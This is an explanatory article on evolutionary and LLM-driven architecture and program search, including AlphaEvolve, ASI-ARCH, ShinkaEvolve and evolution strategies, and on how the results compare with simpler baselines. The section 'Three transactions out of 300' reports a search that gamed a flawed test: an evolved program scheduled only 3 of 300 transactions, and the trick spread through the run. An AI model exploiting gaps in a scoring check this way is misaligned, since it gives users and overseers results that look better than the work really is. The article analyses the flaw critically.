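Most language models use another architecture, the Transformer, which people designed in 2017. Its layers alternate between attention, which lets each word draw information from other words, and a feed-forward step that processes each word separately. In 2019 David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le at Google used tournament selection to improve it, starting from a population of Transformers rather than random networks. Their Evolved Transformer translated as well as a large standard Transformer with 37.6% fewer parameters (weights).

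The search became notorious for its energy use. Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum estimated in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019) that the search would emit 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide equivalent. That is about five times what an average American car emits over its lifetime, including fuel.

*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), by David Patterson and colleagues, recalculated the figure as 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower. The original estimate was 18.7 times too high because Strubell's group had assumed that the search trained full-size models, when it used much smaller stand-ins. The rest of the difference came from Google's chips and data centre, which were more efficient than the average ones the group had assumed. Strubell's group had only the published description to work from. Patterson's co-authors included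 all three designers of the Evolved Transformer, which gave his team better information but also a stake in the result.

Patterson and colleagues also estimated the later savings. Google used the Evolved Transformer in Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, and they calculated that this avoided 48.5 tonnes of emissions in training. If we count one training run of that size as one use, the break-even point is

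3.2 / 48.5 ≈ 0.07 uses, or, with Strubell's figure, 284 / 48.5 ≈ 5.9 uses.

By the corrected figure, a single large model saved about 15 times as much as the search used. Even by the mistaken figure, six such models would have been enough to offset the search.

However, the calculation depends on the evolved design keeping its advantage outside the translation task on which it evolved. Also in 2021, Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google implemented dozens of published changes to the Transformer in one codebase and trained the resulting models under the same conditions. Most changes made no meaningful difference, and those that helped were mostly small or had originated in the same codebase. The Evolved Transformer was not among the clear successes. Later language models mostly kept the standard layout with a few hand-designed changes.

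### Small changes that other models can borrow

David So and colleagues searched again in 2021 for a better language model. Their search built models from basic mathematical operations instead of ready-made layers, so evolution could change the inside of a layer. Most of the improvement in the resulting model, Primer, came from two small changes. The Transformer's feed-forward step uses a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and Primer squares the output of that function. Primer also adds a short convolution to attention, which mixes information from the two preceding positions in the text into each position.

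So and colleagues reported that, at about 500 million parameters, Primer matched the quality of the T5 version of the Transformer with a quarter of the training computation. At 1.9 billion parameters, it needed a third of the standard Transformer's training computation.

Primer came out after Narang's comparison, but other groups have since tried parts of it, including its squared ReLU activation function. Zhengyan Zhang and colleagues compared activation functions in models of about a billion parameters in 2024. Squared ReLU performed about as well as the popular alternatives and left more of the network's activations at zero, which lets a program skip more of the computation. NVIDIA used it in its Nemotron-4 models the same year. Neither tested the fourfold saving, but they show that a change evolved for one model can be useful in others. Squaring a number takes one line of code, so others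 can adopt the change without repeating the search that found it.

### When language models write the architecture

In newer systems, a large language model writes each candidate architecture as code instead of choosing from a fixed set of operations. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, ASI-ARCH, which searched for better forms of linear attention. Standard attention compares each word with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. Linear attention instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the computation only doubles. The search started from DeltaNet, a linear-attention design by human researchers.

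The system narrowed the field in stages:

| Stage | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 experiments |
| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion | about 150 tested, 105 leading results |
| Final test | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 |

(A token is a word or part of a word.) The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours (833 GPU-days), roughly a quarter of the GPU time of one AmoebaNet run, though on different hardware.

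In the final test, the best design averaged 52.01% across 14 benchmarks, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, a strong human design. It beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points, nearly three times Mamba2's margin of 0.34. These differences are small, and the 0.97 comes from the best of five finalists, another of which scored below Mamba2. Eight of the benchmarks had also guided the search, and on the other six the best design beat DeltaNet by only 0.25 points.

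The running cost also went up. The table compares the five finalists with DeltaNet at 1.3 billion parameters on the same hardware.

| Measure | DeltaNet | ASI-ARCH finalists |
|---|---|---|
| Training speed (tokens per second) | 5,063 | 3,426 to 4,168 |
| Speed of reading a prompt (tokens per second) | 23,162 | 11,932 to 13,589 |
| Peak memory | 11.4 GB | 16.3 to 22.8 GB |

All five designs trained more slowly than DeltaNet, read prompts at little more than half its speed, and used at least 42% more memory. The accuracy comparison trained every design on the same amount of text. Given the same GPU time as the five designs, DeltaNet could have trained on 21% to 48% more text, which might have removed some or all of their lead in accuracy. Xu and colleagues' search allowed this trade-off because it stopped a candidate for slowness only if it trained at less than half the baseline's speed. ASI-ARCH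 found more accurate designs, but there is no evidence that it found more efficient ones.

The system also relied on human work. The team gave it about 150 notes from roughly 100 papers on linear attention. A language model classified 48.6% of the ideas in the 105 leading designs as coming from that literature, 44.8% as coming from the system's own earlier experiments, and 6.6% as original.

The discoveries carried over to other models to varying degrees. When the system applied general rules drawn from its findings to three other families of models at 340 million parameters, the average score rose by 0.14 points in one family, 0.35 in another and 2.05 in the third. An outside test changed the designs much more. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model-Guided Evolutionary Discovery of Native Neural Architectures for Spiking*, converted 97 of them into spiking networks, whose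 units exchange brief on-or-off signals instead of ordinary numbers. The ranking of the originals correlated only weakly (0.30) with that of the converted versions.

Zhao's group therefore evolved spiking designs directly. One of them, NeuroGate, had a perplexity of 26.4 on a standard collection of Wikipedia text, against 27.5 for DeltaNet. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.) The group estimates that NeuroGate needs 31.7 times less energy for arithmetic than a standard Transformer, and that another of their designs needs 50.6 times less. Most of this saving probably comes from the spikes, which replace multiplications with additions, and people chose to use spikes before the search began. The estimate also leaves out energy used for anything other than arithmetic, and it was not measured on a chip. Comparing the evolved designs' energy use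 with that of a hand-designed spiking network of equal accuracy would tell us more about what evolution contributed. The search took an estimated 132 GPU-days of training.

*EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a system that does not need even a starting design. One language-model agent proposes a change and another writes the code. The system keeps every design in a family tree and, at each branch, follows the line whose best descendants have scored highest. The score can include a bonus for having fewer parameters. Its networks reached an error of 2.05% on CIFAR-10 and 15.09% on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 categories, and beat the networks found by architecture search that the team used as baselines.

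This is a modest advance on older work. In 2019, Li and Talwalkar had already listed a searched network with an error of 2.08% and a hand-designed one with 2.31%, although training methods differ. Networks first trained on much larger image collections have had errors below 1% on CIFAR-10 for years. The system is notable for working without a human template rather than for its accuracy.

### Making an existing model cheaper

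Other projects start from a trained language model and search for a version that needs less computation, which avoids training each candidate from scratch. For Jet-Nemotron (2025), NVIDIA's researchers took an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family and froze its feed-forward weights. They used a search to choose the few layers that would keep full attention, and switched the rest to a form of linear attention they had designed. They then ran a further search to adjust the sizes of the new parts.

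The 2-billion-parameter version matched or beat Qwen3-1.7B and other small models on many benchmarks. NVIDIA reported that it generated text up to 53.6 times as fast at lengths of about 256,000 tokens, where full attention is slowest. Any design that replaced most of the full attention with a linear form would get much of this speedup. A more relevant baseline for the search is a model with the same number of full-attention layers, spaced evenly. The searched placement was more accurate than even spacing.

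NVIDIA has used a related method, Puzzle, on larger models. Puzzle turned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B into a 51-billion-parameter model that kept 98.4% of the original's accuracy and ran 2.17 times as fast on one GPU. NVIDIA later used it to reduce the 405-billion-parameter version to 253 billion. These are the clearest gains in running efficiency from architecture search on language models, because NVIDIA measured speed directly and the baseline was a model people already used. But neither Jet-Nemotron nor Puzzle used evolution. The search for Jet-Nemotron's attention layers extended the most promising partial solutions, and Puzzle used integer programming, a standard mathematical method for choosing the best combination of parts within set limits.

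### How much of a leading model comes from search?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish full architectures for their strongest models, so outsiders cannot tell how much automated search contributed to them. The published designs of large open models come mainly from people. For example, DeepSeek's researchers designed the compressed form of attention and the system of specialised sub-networks in DeepSeek-V3 (2024). Many open models also use a function called Swish, which Google researchers found with an automated search in 2017, although other researchers had already proposed it by hand.

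Some large models now use linear attention, but in forms that people designed. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) uses Gated DeltaNet, a human refinement of DeltaNet, in most of its layers, even though Gated DeltaNet scored below plain DeltaNet in ASI-ARCH's final test. That test compared models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 15 billion tokens, and its rankings may not predict what works at full scale. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, nearly a thousand times as many.

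## What changes when a language model proposes the variations?

People designed most of the published architectures of today's large language models, but Google has used LLM-driven evolutionary search to make the software and chips behind its models cheaper to run. In its system, AlphaEvolve, a language model writes each variation, as in ASI-ARCH. Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025 but has not made the code public, so outside researchers who want to know whether evolution is responsible for the results mostly test two similar open-source systems: OpenEvolve, which Asankhaya Sharma released in 2025 as an open version of AlphaEvolve, and ShinkaEvolve, from the company Sakana AI.

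### How AlphaEvolve works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, the system's white paper, describe the procedure. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it. The starting program can be crude as long as it runs. The system then repeats five steps:

1. It draws a parent program from an archive of programs it has already tested, along with a few others to serve as inspiration.
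2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, with instructions and any background the user has added, such as equations or research papers.
3. A language model writes an edit to the parent, quoting the lines to replace and giving the new ones.
4. The system applies the edit and scores the result. Easy tests come first, and only programs that do well on them go on to slower ones.
5. The new program goes into the archive with its score.

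The archive has to favour good programs without filling up with near-copies of the best one. It uses two older methods to do this. One divides the population into "islands" that evolve mostly separately. The other, MAP-Elites, keeps the best program of each kind (the best short one and the best long one, say) even if another kind scores higher overall. The first version used two language models, a fast one for many edits and a stronger one for a few better edits.

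The white paper illustrates the loop with a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt shows one earlier program with an accuracy of 79.6% and the current one with 86.2%. In its reply, the model doubles the network's three main blocks to six, on the grounds that the network is too small, and switches to a training method that discourages large weights. Any machine-learning engineer might try these changes, but a random mutation would be very unlikely to produce them.

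### Fewer trials, but dearer ones

As with Verilog, most random changes to ordinary code break it. Earlier researchers avoided this by writing special mutation rules, which are hard to design and may miss what matters in a particular field. A language model doesn't need these rules because it has been trained on a great deal of working code. It can also make several changes together that would be useless separately. If two lines have to change and a random mutation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting each one right, it has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of getting both. A model that detects the connection between the lines can change both in one edit.

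According to Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples from a language model, while its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions. FunSearch also used language models, but they were smaller and had less information in their prompts. The comparison therefore shows the value of better-informed edits over poorly informed ones, but doesn't measure how much either kind of edit improves on random mutation.

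Each edit by a language model also takes far more computation than a random one. One of the sorting-network searches that Ganesan's agents wrote tested about 1.2 million mutants a second on four cores, and no language model can write edits nearly that fast. Random mutation therefore still makes sense where a test takes microseconds. The case for a language model is stronger where tests are slow, and Novikov and colleagues think it feasible to use about 100 compute-hours to test one program.

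### What Google saved

AlphaEvolve's largest reported saving comes from a rule in Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while some of its processors are idle, or the other way round, which strands the unused part. AlphaEvolve started from the rule that Google was already using and produced a new one that fits in a few lines of code. Borg scores each machine that has room for a job and prefers the highest score:

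score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 GB free has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 4 processors and 64 GB free has c = 0.5 and m = 0.125 and scores −4.875. The job goes to the first machine, which has the higher score, because on the second it would leave 56 GB of free memory with only 2 free processors to use it.

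The team tested the rule in a simulator on past workloads and then on newer ones not used in the search. After Google introduced the rule everywhere, measurements showed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel (a program that performs one operation on a chip) used to train Google's Gemini models. The kernel multiplies large matrices by dividing them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the chip and the shapes of the matrices. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for choosing the tile size, using half of a collection of real matrix shapes for the search and the other half to check the result. With this rule, the kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the one Google's experts had written, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%.

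These two figures are consistent. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes 1/1.23 of the time, a saving of 18.7%. To cut total training time by 1%, the kernel must have accounted for about 5.3% of it, which is plausible for one important kernel among many.

DeepMind has not published how much compute the search used, but a generous upper estimate is 500,000 compute-hours, assuming it tested 5,000 programs at 100 compute-hours each. A 1% saving would recover that compute after 50 million compute-hours of training. Timing a kernel takes far less than 100 hours, so the real break-even point is probably much lower. The search also saved labour, but DeepMind's accounts differ on how much. The white paper says it replaced several months of engineering with days of automated experiments, while the announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says it replaced weeks.

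The evidence for a saving in chip design is weaker. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the chips that run its AI models. Human designers had already heavily optimised the circuit, and they confirmed that the change was correct. However, according to the white paper, Google's synthesis tools independently found the same improvement later in the design process, so the finished chip would probably have been just as small without AlphaEvolve. The announcement doesn't mention that the tools found it too, and neither document gives the area or power saved.

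AlphaEvolve also found ways to multiply matrices using fewer multiplications. For two 4 × 4 matrices, the standard method needs 64, and one that Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48, and it lowered the best known count for 13 other combinations of matrix sizes. It evolved a program that searched for these methods using gradients. Applied repeatedly to 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, the new 4 × 4 method would need about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. But it uses complex numbers, and multiplying two of those takes at least three real multiplications, so it doesn't reduce the work of multiplying the real-valued matrices in neural networks.

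### The 2026 review

A year later, Google DeepMind reviewed AlphaEvolve's results in *AlphaEvolve* (2026). By then, Google was regularly using the system in designing its next TPUs. The table lists the main savings in running cost or engineering time.

| User | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Google, rules for what to keep in a cache | found in two days instead of months |
| Google's Spanner database | 20% less extra data written to storage |
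| Google's compilers | software takes up nearly 9% less storage |
| Klarna, a payments company | one large model trains twice as fast |
| Schrödinger, a chemistry software company | models of forces between atoms run and train about four times as fast |
| FM Logistic, a delivery company | routes 10.4% more efficient |

The large multiples are hard to interpret because the review doesn't describe how well people had optimised the earlier versions. Doubling the training speed of a neglected program can be easier than speeding up a carefully tuned one by 1%. Some of the savings are also small in absolute terms. FM Logistic saves over 15,000 km of driving a year. If the 10.4% refers to distance, its routes totalled only about 144,000 km a year, roughly what one or two long-haul trucks cover.

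The Borg and kernel results are more convincing. Engineers at a company with a strong interest in saving computation wrote the earlier rules, and the evolved rules do the same job in the same systems. Google also measured the Borg saving on its actual machines. But all these figures come from Google, which built the system, chose what to publish, and doesn't say how many attempts failed. The engineers also did not have the same computing budget for their own version.

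A university group (Kypriotis, Moiras and colleagues, 2026) reported savings against published human designs in *Agentic Architect*, which used LLM-driven evolutionary search on parts of a processor. One part was the branch predictor, which guesses what a program will do next so that the processor can start early. With the evolved predictor, the processor kept 97.62% of the performance it had with TAGE-SC-L, a leading human design, and the predictor used 10.58% of TAGE-SC-L's area. Modelled power fell by only 4.62%. If the performance and power figures describe the same hardware, performance per watt rose by about 2.3%, a much less impressive gain than the reduction in area. Kypriotis and colleagues had set the search to maximise performance per watt, whereas TAGE-SC-L is known for accurate prediction. A fairer comparison would be with a version of TAGE-SC-L that an engineer had shrunk to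 the same area.

They also evolved prefetchers, which fetch data before the processor requests it. The best one for the cache nearest the processor increased speed by up to 6.7% over the strongest published design they tested, with 3.7% more cache area. The group had to limit area and power during the search because evolution could otherwise have increased speed by adding hardware.

### Twenty dollars per problem

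A strong language model might have found many of these improvements if someone had asked it for a better program a few thousand times. Novikov and colleagues tested this on two mathematical problems by giving the model the same starting program every time, so that it could not build on earlier results. The full AlphaEvolve system did clearly better with the same computing budget. They did not report this test for Borg, the kernel or the TPU circuit.

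*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) reports a broader test on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. It compares ShinkaEvolve with two simpler methods, each with a budget of $20 per problem, using models from the same Gemini family and prompts with little expert advice. The first simpler method is random sampling from the language model. The second, conditioned sampling, generates programs in rounds of 20. From the second round on, each prompt includes three programs chosen at random from those that ran successfully in the previous round, regardless of score.

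Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and conditioned sampling did so on six. The table shows four of the problems, with AlphaEvolve's results for reference. DeepMind has not said what AlphaEvolve's runs cost, but they probably cost much more than $20.

| Problem | Better if | Random sampling | Conditioned sampling | ShinkaEvolve | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
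| Circle packing | higher | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 | 2.63586 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8955 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions | higher | 438 | 438 | 402 | 593 |

Conditioned sampling has variation and inheritance but almost no selection, since a bad program that runs is as likely to reappear in a prompt as a good one. It still had a slightly better average rank than ShinkaEvolve (1.8 against 1.9), so selection between rounds added little on these problems at this price. However, Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one run of ShinkaEvolve per problem, so luck may have decided some of the close results. The count also depends on the set-up. In an earlier workshop version, *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*,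 Gideoni, Tang and colleagues reported that random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the nine problems. Cheap methods can also fall far short, as in the last row of the table, where all three found arrangements with about a quarter to a third fewer spheres than AlphaEvolve's.

The group got a larger improvement from reformulating a problem than from changing the search method. The problem, known as the uncertainty inequality, is to find a function with certain properties that makes a particular quantity as small as possible. Mathematicians had built the function from four standard components and reached 0.3523. AlphaEvolve kept that formulation and reached 0.3521, as did every method in the comparison. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight components and rescaled them to avoid rounding errors. All three methods now reached 0.3482, again for $20 each. This improvement was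 about twenty times as large as the one from search alone. Yang et al. had found something similar for neural networks.

Expert advice in the prompt can distort comparisons too. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes the best known result and suggestions about where to put large and small circles. ShinkaEvolve reached its published record in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. The same advice made both simpler methods perform slightly worse, perhaps because it was written to correct ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes.

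### Comparing by tokens

Researchers often compare these systems by giving each the same number of attempts. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) shows that this favours evolution, because each evolutionary attempt uses more tokens, and companies charge for language models by the token. An evolutionary attempt used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, almost six times as many on average as an independent sample, which used 4,000 to 6,000. A prompt for a fresh sample contains only the task, whereas an evolutionary prompt also contains the program to be edited and part of the archive, and both grow during a run. Some methods also make extra calls to the model to plan the search.

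The group analysed 600 runs of three evolutionary methods, including OpenEvolve, on five tasks, all with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. They then compared evolution with random sampling that used the same number of tokens. Evolution led by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 combinations of task and method, and was slightly behind in one. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it led by 23% to 28%. That problem asks for points in a triangle, placed so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

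Tests with two other language models complicate the picture. The table gives the range of evolution's lead across the three methods.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 23 to 28% | 17 to 26% | not tested |
| Circle packing | 1 to 4% | 1 to 7% | not tested |
| Sending data between data centres | −1 to 5% | not tested | 53 to 59% |
| Scheduling database transactions | 2 to 4% | not tested | 15 to 25% |
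| Scheduling requests to language models | under 1% | not tested | 6 to 15% |

On Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution led by an average of 30%, so its value depends on the model as well as the task. Oved and colleagues consider their main margins lower bounds. Their 8,000 random samples per task used only about a fifth as many tokens as the evolutionary runs, and they stopped each comparison at that token count. By then, doubling the number of random samples added at most 3.6% to the best score, while the evolutionary runs were still improving, so evolution's lead would probably have grown with a larger budget.

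The paper's abstract says that evolution's advantage is often "an accounting artifact", but its results only partly support this. Counting tokens instead of attempts reduced evolution's average lead from 9% to 7% on GPT-5 mini, and from 31% to 30% on Gemini. Taking six times as many random samples doesn't help much once sampling has stopped improving. On most tasks with GPT-5 mini, evolution's lead was small to begin with.

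### Three transactions out of 300

Evolution's largest apparent advantage in the study came from a flaw in a test. The task, a case study in *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), was to write a program that orders 300 database transactions so that they finish quickly. One evolved program scored five times as high as the best from random sampling, but it had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, and the scoring function did not check for the rest. When Oved and colleagues counted only complete schedules, evolution's lead with the method that produced this program fell from 406% to 2%.

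Only 3 of the 120 evolutionary runs on this task ended with such a program, but selection spreads a successful trick within a run. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used it, and more than a third of the candidates had the same score. Random sampling can also find such a trick, but later samples don't inherit it. Evolution has exploited flawed tests in many other projects, and a language model that can analyze the code may find the flaw sooner than random mutation would.

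### Refining one program at a time

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* that feedback is useful, even if random sampling does nearly as well as an evolutionary system. They tested several methods on 40 programming-contest problems that have no known exact solution, giving each method 600,000 tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.6, worth about four dollars, per problem. In refinement, the language model writes a program, sees its test results and errors, and tries to improve it. The prompt includes the best version so far, and also the latest one if it did worse. Independent refinement does this for six turns and then starts again from scratch. FlashEvolve, the group's own system, usually starts again from the best program found so far.

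| Method | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent refinement | 54 | 1,560 |
| FlashEvolve | 41 | 1,542 |
| One long chain of refinement | 36 | 1,458 |
| Random sampling | 96 | 1,426 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 27 | 1,402 |

OpenEvolve, which the group tested separately, scored about 200 points below both independent refinement and FlashEvolve. Random sampling tested the most programs but never improved any of them. ShinkaEvolve improved its programs but tested few within its token limit, partly because programs from its archive filled almost half of each prompt. The small number of programs doesn't fully explain its lower score, because with twice the tokens it tested more programs than FlashEvolve had and still scored 108 points lower.

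Refinement keeps a changed program if it scores better, so we could call it evolution with a population of one, like the sorting-network program SorterHunter. By that definition, the study is evidence for evolution but against the archive.

The group adapted ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve for the test and had an interest in promoting its own system, FlashEvolve. But it reports, against that interest, that none of FlashEvolve's additions to plain refinement made a clear difference. The advantage over random sampling was statistically clear on these 40 problems with Claude, but smaller and less certain on two other sets of problems and with two other companies' models. ShinkaEvolve was still improving when it reached its token limit, so an archive may be worthwhile in longer searches.

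Other results on feedback are similar. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) describes a search for programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between services. With 64 attempts per run, evolution kept improving, while repeated prompting gained little after the first few tries. The comparison matched the number of attempts rather than tokens, so evolution had the larger token budget. The choice of budget can also reverse a ranking between evolutionary methods. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found a task on which the method that looked worst of three in a single run was the best when each had forty runs.

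### What the later rounds change

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined the edits from 121 runs of four systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on 16 tasks. Each run had 100 rounds, but the final program was usually only four to six edits away from the starting one. Most of the other edits contributed nothing to the final program. About 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines that an earlier edit in the same family of programs had deleted.

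The most common type of edit adjusted numbers in the program, such as a step size or the number of repetitions. Edits that brought in an outside software library, made the code faster or changed its basic method were rarer but the most likely to raise the score. Using a language model to adjust numbers takes more computation than necessary, because standard optimisers can do it without reading the code. The group therefore took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned their numbers with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next values to try, with just 24 tests per program. The tuned program matched or beat the best program from the whole run in 13 of the 15 cases where the group compared them. In one case, it scored 0.886, compared with 0.521 for the full run.

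This suggests using a language model to find the structure of a program and an ordinary optimiser to set its numbers. AutoNumerics-Zero already split the work this way, though it used random mutation instead of a language model.

### What the builders say

Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, criticise earlier evolutionary systems for needing thousands of samples. Sakana AI's announcement, also called *ShinkaEvolve*, describes the new system as orders of magnitude more efficient. It set its circle-packing record in 150 rounds, at a cost of about $12. That is an improvement on earlier evolutionary systems, but it doesn't show that evolution does better than simpler uses of the same language models, which is the comparison the 2026 studies make. Part of the saving probably came from the advice in the prompt.

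Some of the people who build these systems contributed to the criticism or have reported similar results. Sebastian Risi, one of Gideoni's co-authors, works at Sakana AI, where Gideoni did part of the work as an intern, and ShinkaEvolve's lead developer helped with the runs. Gideoni and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by George Tsoukalas and others, including several of AlphaEvolve's developers, in which a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding mathematical proofs, with budgets of hundreds of dollars per experiment.

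Sakana AI's best practical example began with human work. The team that won the 2025 ICFP Programming Contest, which included Sakana researcher Takuya Akiba, wrote a solution by hand and then used ShinkaEvolve to improve its performance. DeepMind is now combining language models with other methods of checking and search. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) describes using teams of AI agents to speed up quantum algorithms for chemistry and fusion research, and checking them with formal verification, which relies on mathematical proof rather than test cases.

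## Can evolution train a network as cheaply as gradient descent?

The language models inside systems like AlphaEvolve got their weights from gradient descent, a learning method that people designed. Evolution strategies, a family of evolutionary algorithms that adjust numbers by testing random perturbations of them, can also set a network's weights. This is the most direct test of evolution against a human method in AI, because both can start from the same network and aim for the same score. The finished network needs the same computing resources to run whichever method set its weights, so the methods should be compared on the resources they use in training and how good the network becomes.

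### Two update rules

Let θ be the list of a network's weights and L(θ) its loss, a number that measures how badly it performs. Gradient descent repeats the step

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ),

where η is a step size and the gradient, ∇L(θ), lists how fast the loss rises with each weight. An algorithm called backpropagation finds the whole gradient by running the network forwards once and then working backwards through it. By the usual estimate, the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward one. A full gradient therefore costs about as much as three forward passes, whether the network has a thousand weights or a billion.

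Evolution strategies use only forward passes. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, describe the version that later work builds on. Each round draws n random perturbations ε₁ to εₙ, each with one number per weight, scores the n perturbed networks, and applies

θ ← θ + α × (1/nσ) × [F(θ + σε₁)ε₁ + … + F(θ + σεₙ)εₙ].

Here F is the score (higher is better), σ sets the size of the perturbations and α is the step size. The rule blends all the perturbations into one new parent, giving more weight to those that scored well, instead of keeping the best candidates. If the perturbations are small, the blended step points along the gradient on average, so evolution strategies use many tests to estimate the direction that backpropagation computes exactly.

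### From 2 dimensions to 1,000

The loss ½(x² + y²) has its minimum at (0, 0), and its gradient at the point (3, 4) is also (3, 4). A common way to estimate this gradient is to test each perturbation together with its mirror image. With σ = 0.1 and the perturbation (1, 0.5), the two test points are (3.1, 4.05) and (2.9, 3.95), and their losses differ by 1. Dividing by 2σ gives a slope of 5, and multiplying the perturbation by that slope gives an estimate of (5, 2.5). A second perturbation, (−1, 1), has a slope of 1 and gives an estimate of (−1, 1). The average of the two estimates is (2, 1.75), which is shorter than the true gradient but points within 12° of it.

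Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, give a formula for the error. With N mirrored pairs in d dimensions,

expected squared error ÷ squared length of the gradient = (d + 1)/N.

The table applies this to the same bowl-shaped loss, with 30 pairs per step and the best possible step size.

| | 2 dimensions | 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Relative squared error of the estimate | 0.1 | 33 |
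| Average loss removed per step | 91% | 2.9% |
| Steps to remove 99% of the loss | 2 | 156 |
| Tests needed | 120 | 9,360 |

Gradient descent reaches this minimum in a single step in either case, using about as much compute as three tests. On a real network it needs many steps, but each still takes only about as much compute as three forward passes. Using more pairs per step would reduce the number of steps evolution needs, but not the total number of tests.

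Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding*, point out that the number of perturbations needed to keep the error constant is proportional to the number of weights. Testing each perturbation also takes computation roughly proportional to the number of weights, so the computation per step grows with the square of the model's size.

### Learning to walk in ten minutes

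Salimans's group at OpenAI applied evolution strategies to reinforcement learning, where backpropagation can't supply an exact gradient either. Nobody can differentiate a video game's score, so the standard methods try random actions and use backpropagation to make the successful ones more likely. The resulting gradient estimate is noisy, as it is with evolution strategies, and the noise grows with the number of actions in an episode. An evolution strategy perturbs the weights only once per episode, so longer episodes don't add this noise.

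The method is also easy to spread over many machines. If the machines share their random seeds, each can reconstruct every other machine's perturbations, so it needs to send only a score, not a whole gradient. With 1,440 parallel workers, Salimans and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk in under 10 minutes. On Atari games, one hour of training took about as much computation as the published one-day runs of A3C, a leading reinforcement-learning method. The evolutionary method did better than A3C on 23 games and worse on 28.

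The evolutionary method needed between 3 and 10 times as much play as A3C to match its final performance on most games. However, it did without backpropagation and a second network, which cut the computation for a given amount of play to about a third. Together, these figures suggest that it used about one to three times as much computation in total. Its advantage was that anyone with a thousand processors could train a network faster.

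### Fine-tuning language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to fine-tune seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning adjusts an already trained model for a particular task. Few people had expected evolution strategies to work on models with billions of weights. The researchers perturbed every weight, using only 30 perturbations per round. The main task, Countdown, is to reach a target number by arithmetic, for example 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950.

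They compared the results with two reinforcement-learning methods. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and makes the better-than-average ones more likely, while PPO evaluates answers against a second network's predictions. The table shows the accuracy of four of the models, using the better of two GRPO settings.

| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
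| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 11.2% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

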